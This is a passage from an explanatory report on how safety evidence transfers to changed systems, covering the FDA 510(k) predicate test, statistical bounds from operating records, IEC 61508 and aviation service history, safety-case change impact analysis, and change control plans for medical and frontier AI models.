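The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. A month later, Congress told the FAA to re-examine how it amends type certificates, but as of August 2026 the main requirement still covers the change and the areas it affects.

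### The 510(k) test for medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices that need a review before sale pass through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on the market. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval instead, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness and typically a clinical trial. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the test as a series of decisions:

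1. *Is the predicate legally marketed?* If not, the comparison can't begin.
2. *Do the devices have the same intended use?* If not, they are not equivalent.
3. *Do they have the same technological characteristics?* If so, they are equivalent.
4. *If the technology differs, does it raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?* If so, they are not equivalent.
5. *Are there acceptable methods for testing the effects of the differences, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective?* If so, they are equivalent.

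In the fourth step, reviewers compare which questions apply to the new and old devices, and leave the answers for later. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer puts a new coating on a knee implant. Reviewers must ask whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how the implant is fixed in place. They had to ask the same questions about the older implant's coating, so the new implant goes on to testing. In another, a manufacturer replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with an electrical one, such as a laser. Heat from the new tool could harm the embryo, which was not a concern with the old tool, so the FDA finds the new one not equivalent. An infusion pump with a lighter battery would probably reach the testing stage, because reviewers of the old pump also had to ask whether its battery could drive the alarm.

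The FDA is similarly careful about intended use. Moving a device from hospital to home can create a new intended use, as it might for the pump that a nurse checked every hour. A surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue does not automatically count as equivalent when it is intended to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. To treat it, doctors have to destroy tissue in a complex pattern, which adds risks and requires evidence that patients improve.

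In practice, a new intended use accounts for only about 10% of the FDA's findings of non-equivalence, and the FDA rarely rejects a device because its technology raises different questions.

The review does not assess whether the predicate itself is safe. The predicate only has to be legally marketed, and the law disqualifies it only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. A device that has had a serious recall can therefore still serve as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices cleared on such predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a recall in the most serious category as matched controls.

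### "No less safe" and "safe"

A device can be no less safe than its predicate and still be unsafe. Showing that it poses no more risk than the predicate proves that its risk is acceptable only if the predicate's own risk was within the limit that the regulator would accept.

Suppose L, the highest risk the regulator would accept, is one serious injury per 10,000 patients, and a predicate device injures one patient in 1,000. A new device that injures one in 1,100 passes the comparison, although its risk is about nine times the limit. The comparison can also be too strict. If the predicate injured only one patient in a million, a new device that injured one in 100,000 would fail, although its risk is a tenth of the limit.

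The main criticism in the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), a review the FDA had requested, was that the process determines only whether a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate, and not whether it is safe and effective. When Congress created the system in 1976, devices already on the market became the first predicates, and nobody had systematically assessed their safety. Later clearances built on them, and the FDA's records were too poor to trace the links. Manufacturers also don't have to choose the best predicate. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, and all of them could still serve as predicates. The Institute concluded that the FDA should replace the procedure.

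Shapiro (2014), a lawyer who specialises in FDA regulation, argues in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that the Institute was describing the law as it stood before Congress revised it in 1990. The FDA classifies whole types of device, and classes I and II are for types that regulatory controls can make reasonably safe and effective. Shapiro argues that when the FDA finds a new device equivalent to one in these classes, it also finds that the new device belongs to a type with reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In its own guidance, the FDA claims only that it relies "in part" on an earlier finding of such assurance for the predicate.

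Shapiro's argument does supply the missing premise, r(S) ≤ L, but it comes from the classification rather than the comparison, so it is only as good as the evidence about the type. As Shapiro acknowledges, advisory panels generally classified the older types without looking at specific devices in detail. Decades of use since then may show that a type such as the stethoscope is safe, but they are weaker evidence where a type has spread to new uses. According to Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA cleared 547 surgical meshes over 34 years, in nearly every medical specialty. In 2014 the agency proposed to move one use, the repair of pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, into the high-risk class. A 510(k) clearance by itself therefore supports only the relative claim, and supporting the absolute claim requires evidence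 about the predicate or its type.

A regulator can avoid the problem by not using a predicate. Kessler and Phillips describe the EU's approach, under which each device must meet a list of essential principles regardless of what is already on sale. This removes the need to trust a predicate, but the manufacturer must then produce evidence that it might otherwise have taken from the earlier device.

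### What recalls show about the 510(k) procedure

Critics of the 510(k) procedure have looked for its effects in recalls. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) procedure, 21 (19%) had received premarket approval and eight (7%) had been exempt from review. They concluded that reform was needed to keep patients safe.

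Shapiro mainly objects that the study left out how many devices came through each route. Of the devices that need a review, about 98% go through 510(k) and 2% through premarket approval or a similar route for rare conditions. If the devices in use followed the same split, the 2% accounted for 19% of the serious recalls, and an approved device was about 13 times as likely to have one as a cleared device. Shapiro also objects that 13 of the 80 cleared devices belonged to old high-risk types that were using the 510(k) route only until the FDA decided how to classify them. Shapiro excludes those 13 and puts the 510(k) share at 59%, but still counts them in the total of 113. Removing them from the total as well gives a share of 67%, so this objection changes little.

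Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, supplied the missing denominators. They took 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017 and 310 that received premarket approval, and followed them all to the end of 2019. They had expected cleared devices to be riskier and found the opposite:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
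| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After allowing for time on the market, they estimated that approved devices had 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

This is good evidence against the claim that most dangerous devices come from 510(k) because its standard is lax, but poor evidence that comparison with a predicate makes devices safer. Premarket approval is for devices such as pacemakers, which can kill a patient when they fail, and manufacturers and regulators watch these devices more closely. The study also counts devices differently for the two routes. Suppose two companies each sell 20 successive versions of a device, and each recalls one version. The first uses premarket approval and files the later versions as supplements, so the study counts one device, which was recalled. The second needs a new 510(k) clearance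 for each version, so the study counts 20 devices, of which 5% were recalled. A fair test would follow devices of similar risk through both routes.

Even a thorough review before sale may not predict recalls well. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices and their trials were not significantly associated with later recalls.

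The better defence of 510(k) is that it directs testing to what has changed. Under premarket approval, the FDA may not use one company's data to assess another's device without permission, so each applicant has to produce its own. Under 510(k), each clearance adds to a shared body of decisions, which Shapiro compares to the common law. Companies also have a reason to choose recent predicates, because a device that differs more from its predicate needs more testing. In a sample of 200 clearances, the median age of the predicates was 53 months.

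Shapiro says that this approach is scientifically sound because reviewers can usually assess the elements of a device's safety separately, such as its electrical safety, mechanical strength and compatibility with the body. That is plausible for a bone plate or a catheter. But Boeing and the FAA wrongly treated the changes to the 737 MAX as separable too. The argument for testing only the differences is therefore weakest for devices whose software, sensors and users depend on one another.

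Despite criticism, the 510(k) procedure remains in wide use. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, published by Dhawan, Boric and colleagues in July 2026, described it as the predominant route to the US market. Draft FDA guidance on when manufacturers should include clinical data would move some applications closer to a direct demonstration of safety. Clinical data may be most needed for devices that use AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, from 2025, found that recalls of these devices were uncommon but tended to come soon after clearance, and mostly involved products without clinical validation.

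## How much operating history counts for a changed system

A railway company that uses a reference system has to show that the system has run safely in service. Makers of pumps and aircraft also like to cite such records. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves about the system that produced it. How much it proves about a changed system also depends on a judgement about the change, and the record cannot provide that judgement.

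### What a clean record proves

Suppose a control program has run for t hours without failing, and fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. We have seen that it takes about three million clean hours to show that such a rate is below one in a million, and the same calculation can start from the record instead. Setting e^(−λt), the chance of such a run, to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

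λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

If a program runs for t hours without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/t per hour. For a million hours, that bound is 3 failures per million hours.

If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a 95% probability that this particular program's failure rate is at most 3/t. The 95% confidence bound is also 3/t, but strictly speaking, "95% confidence" is not the probability that this program meets the bound.

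If a program's inputs arrive in an unpredictable mix, a fault will be triggered at some average rate, and a long clean record is evidence that this rate is low. Squair (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, an email to a list for safety engineers, argues instead that hours of operation have no bearing on software safety. Software doesn't wear out, he reasons, and it may contain a fatal fault that its surroundings have never triggered, in which case a million clean hours are just luck. He is right that the record covers only the kinds of input the program received. Each mile also provides less evidence than the formula assumes if a vehicle drives the same quiet road every day. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious bounds that allow for doubt about that assumption.

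The bound therefore applies to one program with one pattern of use, and only if somebody would have noticed a failure.

### Discounting the old record

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they reuse data from an earlier trial. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes one solution, Ibrahim and Chen's power prior. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible value of the unknown rate, to a power a between 0 and 1. The old data count for nothing when a is 0 and as much as new data when a is 1.

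For a clean record, the arithmetic is simple:

(e^(−λt))^a = e^(−λat)

If old hours have a weight of a, then t old hours count as a × t hours. At a weight of 0.1, a million old hours count as 100,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises tenfold, from 3 to 30 failures per million hours. New hours count in full, so if the changed program runs for 200,000 hours without failing, its total is 300,000 hours and the bound falls to 10 failures per million hours.

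The result depends heavily on the weight. At 0.5, the million hours give a bound of 6 failures per million hours, and at 0.01 they give 300. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that the weight can be difficult to elicit from experts. Statisticians can try several weights to see how much the result changes, or treat the weight as unknown and estimate it from the data. But *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* calls estimating it from the data problematic, and for rare failures it is close to hopeless. Suppose a change raises the failure rate to one per 10,000 hours. The new version still has a 90% chance of running for its first 1,000 hours without failing. Both records would then be clean, which would suggest a high weight even though the old record deserved a low one.

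A fixed weight also sets no limit on how strong a claim the old record can support. At a weight of 0.1, a billion old hours count as 100 million, which gives a bound of 3 failures per 100 million hours for a version that nobody has run. Yet no matter how long the old record is, it contains no evidence of a fault that the change introduced. Discounting makes sense when the old and new cases differ slightly in many ways, as patients in two trials do, but it suits software less well because a single changed line may be harmless or disastrous.

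### The chance that the new version is no worse

The other approach is to state a probability that the target is no worse than the source. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the source meets the bound of 3 failures per million hours, and 90% sure that the target fails no more often than the source. The target can miss the bound only if the source misses it, which has a 5% chance, or if the target is worse than the source, which has a 10% chance. The chance of either is at most 15%, so the engineer can be at least 85% sure that the target meets the bound.

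This holds however the two doubts are related. The figure is lowest, at 85%, if the two doubts never both turn out to be right. If they are independent, it is slightly higher, at 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%.

More operating hours on the old version do little to strengthen the guarantee for the new one. If the engineer became 99.9% sure of the old version, the guarantee for the new one would rise only to 89.9%, and it can never pass 90%. This is more realistic than a fixed discount, because no amount of experience with the old version can remove a doubt about the change. Each further replacement would add its own doubt.

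The calculation also sets no limit on the target's failure rate in the other 15% of cases. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, recommends adding a weaker backup claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. Suppose the engineer is certain that the target fails at most once in 10,000 hours. The average rate is then at most 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 100, or about 18 failures per million hours. About 15 of those 18 failures come from the 15% doubt, so the backup claim matters more here than the precise value of the main one.

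### Where the 90% could come from

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists several reasons to think that a new system is no worse than the old one. Its developers may have fixed known defects, added an independent safety monitor, or built it with methods that usually produce fewer faults. The test environment may be harsher than the real one. In each case, the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made things worse.

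Few companies could say how often their new versions have been at least as reliable as the old ones. Engineers often rely informally on the belief that a new version will be no worse, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, knew of no case of anyone putting a number on it. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers make software better more often than they make it worse. Combined with 95% confidence in the old version, that guarantees only 45% confidence in the new one.

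Even a company with good records would know mostly about the changes that went badly wrong. To notice that an update had raised the failure rate from one to two per million hours, it would need many millions of hours of operation on both versions. If it counts every update without a reported problem as a success, its 90% figure will be too high. That figure should also depend on the source's record, because an exceptionally good source is harder to match.

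### Testing a replacement that is thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues worked out what a cautious assessor may conclude after testing the new system as well. One intended application is replacing a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Such a system is idle most of the time, so they measure its probability of failing on a demand, which is an occasion when it needs to act. They assume that the tests are independent and representative of real demands, and that the new system passes all of them.

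To use ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor would have to give a probability for every possible combination of the two systems' failure rates. Few people could justify so much detail. Littlewood and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Many sets of probabilities fit these two statements, and the method finds the set that makes the new system look worst after the tests.

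Before any tests, the worst-case average probability of failure is about 11%, because the assessor's doubts add up to 11% and nothing yet rules out a new system that fails every time. Ten successful tests cut the average to about 0.5%, because a system that always fails would not pass any. The table shows how the average changes with more tests, and if the assessor can also defend a 50% chance that the old system has no faults.

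| Successful tests of the new system | Worst-case failures per 1,000 demands | With a 50% chance that the old system is fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.037 |

Without the extra belief, the worst case never falls below one failure in 1,000 demands, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has assumed only that the old system is no worse than that and that the new one is no worse than the old. Both assumptions would hold if each system's failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, so the method has to allow for that case. If there is evidence that the old system might be better than the limit, the assessor can add a belief about how much better. For example, if there is some chance that the old system is perfect, the new one may be perfect too, and passing tests can then make that increasingly likely.

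Littlewood and colleagues also found that a method that looks cautious can underestimate the failure rate. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might give it the same range of likely failure rates, then update that range with test results. In one example, the old system fails on average about once in 1,000 demands, with wide uncertainty either way. After 100,000 successful tests, this method gives the new system a rate of about 9 failures per million demands, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 26 per million.

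The shortcut is too optimistic because tests rule out terrible systems quickly but mediocre ones slowly. Suppose the old system might be terrible, and the new one is better but still mediocre. The new system is then more likely than a terrible one to pass a long series of tests despite a serious fault. So an improvement can make the test results less informative, and an assessor who ignores this will trust them too much.

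No single set of pessimistic assumptions works for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that assumptions that give the highest average failure rate can give an optimistic answer to another question, such as how confident one can be that the rate is below a limit.

### When a better record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues applied the method to such limits, with an autonomous vehicle as one example. The company wants to be 95% sure that the vehicle has at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the US average for human drivers. It is already 90% sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer than that. With no other record to draw on, it needs about 75 million miles without a fatal accident. (The 3/t rule, which gives no credit for the company's prior belief, would require 300 million.)

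Suppose the company also has a clean record from an earlier version or another city. As that record grows, the new vehicle needs fewer miles of its own, and under some assumptions none. But once the old record passes several hundred million miles, the number of new miles required starts to rise again, without limit.

This follows from what the company has said, though it seems absurd. The company is confident that the new vehicle is no worse than the old one, but it has not said that this would still be true if the old one turned out to be superb. As the old vehicle's record grows, it becomes more likely that the old vehicle is superb. In the worst case, the new one then falls just short of the target. Salako and colleagues agree that experience rarely supports such a belief, but the company's stated assumptions don't exclude it.

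Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed the problem with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. The new system must be no worse with probability φ, whatever the old system's true failure rate. Let p be the highest acceptable probability of failure and ε the lower one that the developers were aiming for. As the clean record of the old system grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new one, after n successful trials of its own, approaches

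φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This result assumes that φ is higher than the developers' initial confidence of reaching ε. If the new system has had no trials, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ, the same ceiling as in the simple sum above. With the vehicle figures and a φ of 95%, an unlimited old record would raise the company's confidence from 90% to 95%. About 75 million clean miles in the new vehicle would do the same, so the old record can count for no more than that many new miles.

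Engineers can justify assuming unconditional improvement when they add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor works as intended, the new system can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. The assumption is much harder to defend for a replacement built from scratch, because even if better methods produce better systems on average, that doesn't show that a particular replacement is better than an unusually good predecessor. The assumption also fails for many updates to autonomous vehicles because, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note, a change that improves performance need not improve safety.

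### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

Standards bodies have mostly avoided these calculations. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts some evidence that a component is "proven in use". But Salako and colleagues explain that the experience must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so the record of a slightly different version counts for nothing. They consider this too harsh, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. They argue that the old record is still relevant, "but a little less so". As the choice of a discount shows, nobody has a reliable way to determine how much less.

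The strict rule also makes the highest safety claims almost impossible to support. For functions in continuous use, the top safety level in IEC 61508 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence from operating history alone takes 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand machines running continuously would need 34 years to accumulate those hours, and few companies leave software unchanged for that long.

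People who work on the standard are unhappy with it too. The German national committee thought its criteria for "proven in use" were inappropriate, Ladkin (2013) wrote in the email discussion that Squair joined. An annex on statistical methods recommends these methods particularly for operating systems, compilers and other system software, according to a passage quoted in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016). But an operating system is a difficult case, because its operating hours come from many applications that each use it differently. Ladkin had already concluded in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) that the annex was not a helpful guide.

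### Service history in aviation

DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, lets a company propose "product service history" as an alternative way to meet some of the guidance's objectives. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists four headings in the guidance on service history: whether the history is relevant, whether there is enough of it, how the company collected and analysed problems, and what the company must put in its certification plan.

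Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) turned this guidance into more detailed questions in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a study the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy. They ask whether the product has the same connections, uses the same functions and modes, and exchanges the same kind of data, within the same range and at the same rate. They don't insist on an identical part number, because a new number may only mean that a supplier has replaced a resistor or tidied some code. If the new surroundings are physically harsher, the company may need extra endurance tests.

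These questions suit modified products better than the rule in IEC 61508 does, but applying them rarely leaves a company with a service record it can use. Mutuel and colleagues found that most paths through their decision process ended with the company discarding the record. They also knew of no numerical test for when two environments are similar enough. In their industrial practice, companies claimed credit for service history only for hardware at assurance level D or below, near the bottom of a scale that starts at A.

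The records are often poor. Airlines may report a fault without the flight hours, and a repair shop in a hurry may replace a whole set of components without finding out which one failed. A problem that an airline classed as minor can also become major on another aircraft. If nobody knows the number of hours or failures, the 3/t bound can't be used.

### The same pump in an emergency department

The differences between these approaches are clearest when people start using a product differently. Suppose an infusion pump has run for a million hours on general wards without a failure. It spent 1,000 of those hours in rapid mode and delivered drugs slowly for the rest. A hospital now wants to use the same pump, with the same software, in its emergency department, where it will be in rapid mode 10% of the time.

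Let λs be the pump's failure rate per hour in slow mode and λr its rate in rapid mode. The same reasoning that gave 3/t now gives, with 95% confidence:

999,000λs + 1,000λr ≤ 3

In the emergency department, the overall failure rate will be 0.9λs + 0.1λr. In the worst case consistent with the record, all the risk lies in rapid mode, with λs = 0 and λr = 0.003. The pump would then fail 300 times per million hours, compared with the upper bound of 3 derived from its earlier use. The bound is a hundred times higher because the share of time in rapid mode has risen from 0.1% to 10%.

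Under IEC 61508, the old record would not count, because the conditions of use are no longer identical. Excluding it avoids the error but also discards good evidence about slow mode. The aviation questions would probably reveal the change too, because Mutuel and colleagues ask about differences in workload as well as in functions, but they give no figure for an acceptable difference. An engineer who counted only a tenth of the record would get a bound of 30 per million, ten times too low for the worst case.

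To claim that the pump will do no worse in its new job, the hospital needs evidence that emergency use is no harder on it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also covers one system in two environments, and cite Ariane 501, where engineers wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding. If rapid infusions put more strain on the pump, the hospital has no basis for its 90%.

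The calculation also shows which evidence is missing. If the manufacturer runs pumps in rapid mode for another 99,000 hours without a failure, the bound for the emergency department falls back to 3 per million. A hundred pumps could do that in about six weeks, whereas starting again would take a million hours of operation. This works only if the engineers know that the mode matters and that, within each mode, failures are as likely in the emergency department as on the wards. If the old pumps had never used rapid mode, even a billion hours without a failure would put no limit on how often pumps fail in that mode.

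## Finding which parts of a safety case survive a change

The pump in the emergency department needed new evidence only about rapid mode, as long as nothing else that mattered had changed. Engineers can treat a whole safety case the same way, by tracing each change to the claims that depend on it and keeping the evidence for the other claims, rather than judging how similar the two systems are overall. They call this change impact analysis.

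### Tracing one change

Suppose a tram brakes automatically when a sensor detects an obstacle on the track, and its operator has to fit a new sensor because the supplier has stopped making the old one. The main claim in the safety case is that the tram stops before it hits anything. With invented figures, the claims that support it might be:

| Claim | Evidence | With the new sensor |
|---|---|---|
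| The sensor detects obstacles within 40 metres | Trials of the old sensor | Repeat |
| Braking starts within 1 second of an obstacle coming into range | 0.1 seconds for the sensor plus 0.4 for the controller | Measure the new sensor and add again |
| From 30 km/h, the brakes stop the tram within 20 metres | Track tests | Keep |
| If the sensor fails, the controller applies the brakes | Tests with the sensor unplugged | Repeat and extend |

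*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) sets out five steps for updating a case like this. Kelly and McDermid draw the case as a diagram, with lines connecting each claim to its evidence and to its context, meaning the assumptions and operating limits behind it. For the tram, the steps would go like this:

1. *Recognise the challenge.* The engineers list how the new sensor differs, including its range, its delay and the ways it can fail.
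2. *Mark it on the diagram.* They put a cross over each piece of evidence or context that these differences call into question, such as the detection trials.
3. *Follow the links.* A cross on a piece of evidence casts doubt on the claim it supports, and on every claim above that. A cross on context also spreads downwards. If the operator raised the speed limit as well, every claim and test that assumed the old limit would be in doubt.
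4. *Choose a repair.* The engineers can find new evidence, weaken a claim or narrow the conditions it covers. If the new sensor sees only 25 metres in fog, the operator could limit trams to 15 km/h in fog.
5. *Rebuild the argument.* They start with the highest damaged claim and work down to the evidence, restating claims where necessary.

A repair can also undermine other parts of the safety case. A second sensor for fog would give the controller more data to process, and it might then take longer than 0.4 seconds, so the engineers have to trace the effects of the repair as well.

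The track tests still apply only because the testers measured from the moment the brakes received a command. If they had measured from the moment an obstacle appeared, the result would have included the old sensor's delay.

Margins also reduce how much of the argument a change affects. If the new sensor takes 0.3 seconds, braking starts after 0.7 seconds, which is still within the 1-second limit, so the claims that depend on meeting that limit don't need to be revisited. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a reactor's shutdown system has to respond within five seconds, and engineers discover a flaw in the tool that calculated its worst case as 2.7 seconds. Separate tests still give the claim some support while the engineers redo the calculation.

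Following the links shows which parts a change could affect, and an engineer must then decide which ones it does affect. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reasons for each decision that a part is unaffected. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of published methods, finds that these methods flag more of a safety case than a change affects. It also finds that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

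Missing links are more dangerous than surplus ones. Kelly and McDermid describe how train drivers might hear a warning buzzer so often that they learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment would be unchanged, but the safety case depended, perhaps implicitly, on drivers responding to the warning. Change impact analysis therefore still relies on an argument from similarity, namely that everything the links don't connect to the change, including the people and surroundings, has stayed the same.

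### Modules and contracts

In a modular safety case, each major part of the system has its own argument and a contract, which states what the part guarantees and what it needs from the others. The tram's sensor might guarantee to report any obstacle within 40 metres in at most 0.4 seconds if its power supply stays above 20 volts. If the new sensor meets the same guarantee with the same power supply, the engineers rewrite the sensor's argument and leave the others unchanged. If it doesn't, they also re-examine the arguments that relied on the broken guarantee.

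Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate propose deriving contracts from fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that can lead to an accident. They use sensitivity analysis, which shows how far a figure can change before a conclusion fails. Suppose the tram is limited to 10 dangerous braking failures per million hours, and any failure of the sensor, the controller or the brakes causes one. If the controller fails 3 times in that period and the brakes twice, the sensor's contract can allow up to 5 failures. A sensor that fails once could then be replaced with one that fails 4 times, because the total would be 9, which is within the limit.

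But two suppliers cannot both use the same spare failures. With the old sensor, the brakes could have had up to 6 failures. If the brakes have 6 and the sensor has 4, each supplier has kept to the figure it was given, but the total is 13.

A contract also covers only the interactions somebody thought to write down. A new sensor could meet every guarantee and still cause radio interference that disrupts the controller.

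### What regression tests can show

Regression tests can catch side effects that the tracing missed. If the new sensor's interference slows the controller, repeating the old timing test may reveal it, even though no line on the diagram connects the two.

Tests written for the old system can miss new ways of failing. The old tram sensor could fail only by going silent, so the testers unplugged it and checked that the brakes came on. The new sensor passes that test too, but it can also freeze and keep reporting a clear track. Passing the old tests shows that the new version still does what those tests check, but a new way of failing needs a new test.

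A test of how well a system does its job may also provide no information about its safety. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared three ways of installing upgrades to the AI components of embodied agents, such as robots. Task success rates were similar for all three, between 65% and 73%. Installing every upgrade without checks gave a slightly higher success rate than checking upgrades first, but it let in every unsafe upgrade. Checks before activation cut the rate of unsafe activations by 60 percentage points.

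### When every weight may move

All these methods assume that a change has local effects. In ordinary software, an engineer who changes one function can list the other functions that use it. But suppose the tram recognises obstacles with a camera and a neural network, and the developer retrains the network on pictures of snow. Retraining may change all the weights, and a single weight can affect the output for many different inputs, so nobody can find the weights used to recognise cyclists and confirm that they are still the same.

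The tracing still works, but it marks everything the network does as affected by the change. The track tests of the brakes remain valid. The developer has to repeat the tests with pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, even though it wanted to change only how the network handles snow.

A contract can still limit how much retraining the network affects the rest of the safety case, but only testing can show whether the retrained network meets it. If the network recognises all of 1,000 randomly chosen obstacles, we can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 3 in 1,000. A contract for a general-purpose language model is hard even to write, because people use the model for so many things and fine-tuning it on one narrow task can change its behaviour on others.

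Retraining may leave most of a model's behaviour as it was, but developers can't tell from the change itself which parts stayed the same. Regulators and researchers have therefore proposed ways to manage updates without tracing them inside the model.

### Change control plans for medical AI

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, for instance through another 510(k) comparison. Since a law of December 2022, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The agency explained what it expects for AI devices in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has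 three parts:

- *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- *Modification protocol.* This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance, and test data kept apart from the training data.
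- *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should test each new version against both the original device and the latest one, and commit to dropping any change that fails for a reason it can't resolve.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software and sell the new version if it raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a stated margin of the original's. Another retrained version can predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability because the plan contained no tests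 of prediction.

The manufacturer in this story noticed a useful ability that its planned tests were not designed to find. Those tests could just as easily miss an unexpected weakness.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a company used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the overall sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining. It also had to do no worse than the previous version, within a margin, for subgroups of patients. Overall figures can hide a serious loss in a subgroup. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a disease, the old software detects 900, including 45 of the 50 in a small subgroup. A new version that detects 910 looks better, even if it finds only 30 of those 50.

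A plan like this relies on the claim that the tests and subgroups chosen for the old network also cover the ways the new one can fail. This claim is less obvious than the one it replaces, that the two networks are similar, and it is more plausible for software that answers a single diagnostic question than for a chatbot. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the 2025 guidance does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

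According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and manufacturers still generally avoid changing the models after authorisation. Even if a model stays the same, its results can get worse as patients or hospital equipment change, and the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture gradual decline.

The EU's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of EU device law would introduce plans like the FDA's. The paper *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them.

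### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are even less able to list changes in advance, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Cârlan and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, propose a dynamic safety case. It links claims to live measurements so that software can help revise the case as the system changes.

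These measurements are safety performance indicators, an idea from the autonomous vehicle standard UL 4600. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and has a threshold. Crossing the threshold indicates the claim is false. Some indicators give early warning, while others, such as accident rates, change only after harm has occurred.

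Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with making weapons, and measures the refusal rate every week on a fixed set of prompts. If an update lowers the rate to 98%, the software marks the claim, and engineers can follow the links upwards as they did for the tram.

The figure could also stay at 99% while the danger grows. The old model may have given useless advice in the 1% of cases where it failed to refuse, while a more capable successor gives instructions that work. Using the same threshold for both assumes that their failures are equally harmful. The claims also have to cover the new model's dangers, because a danger that no claim covers will have no indicator.

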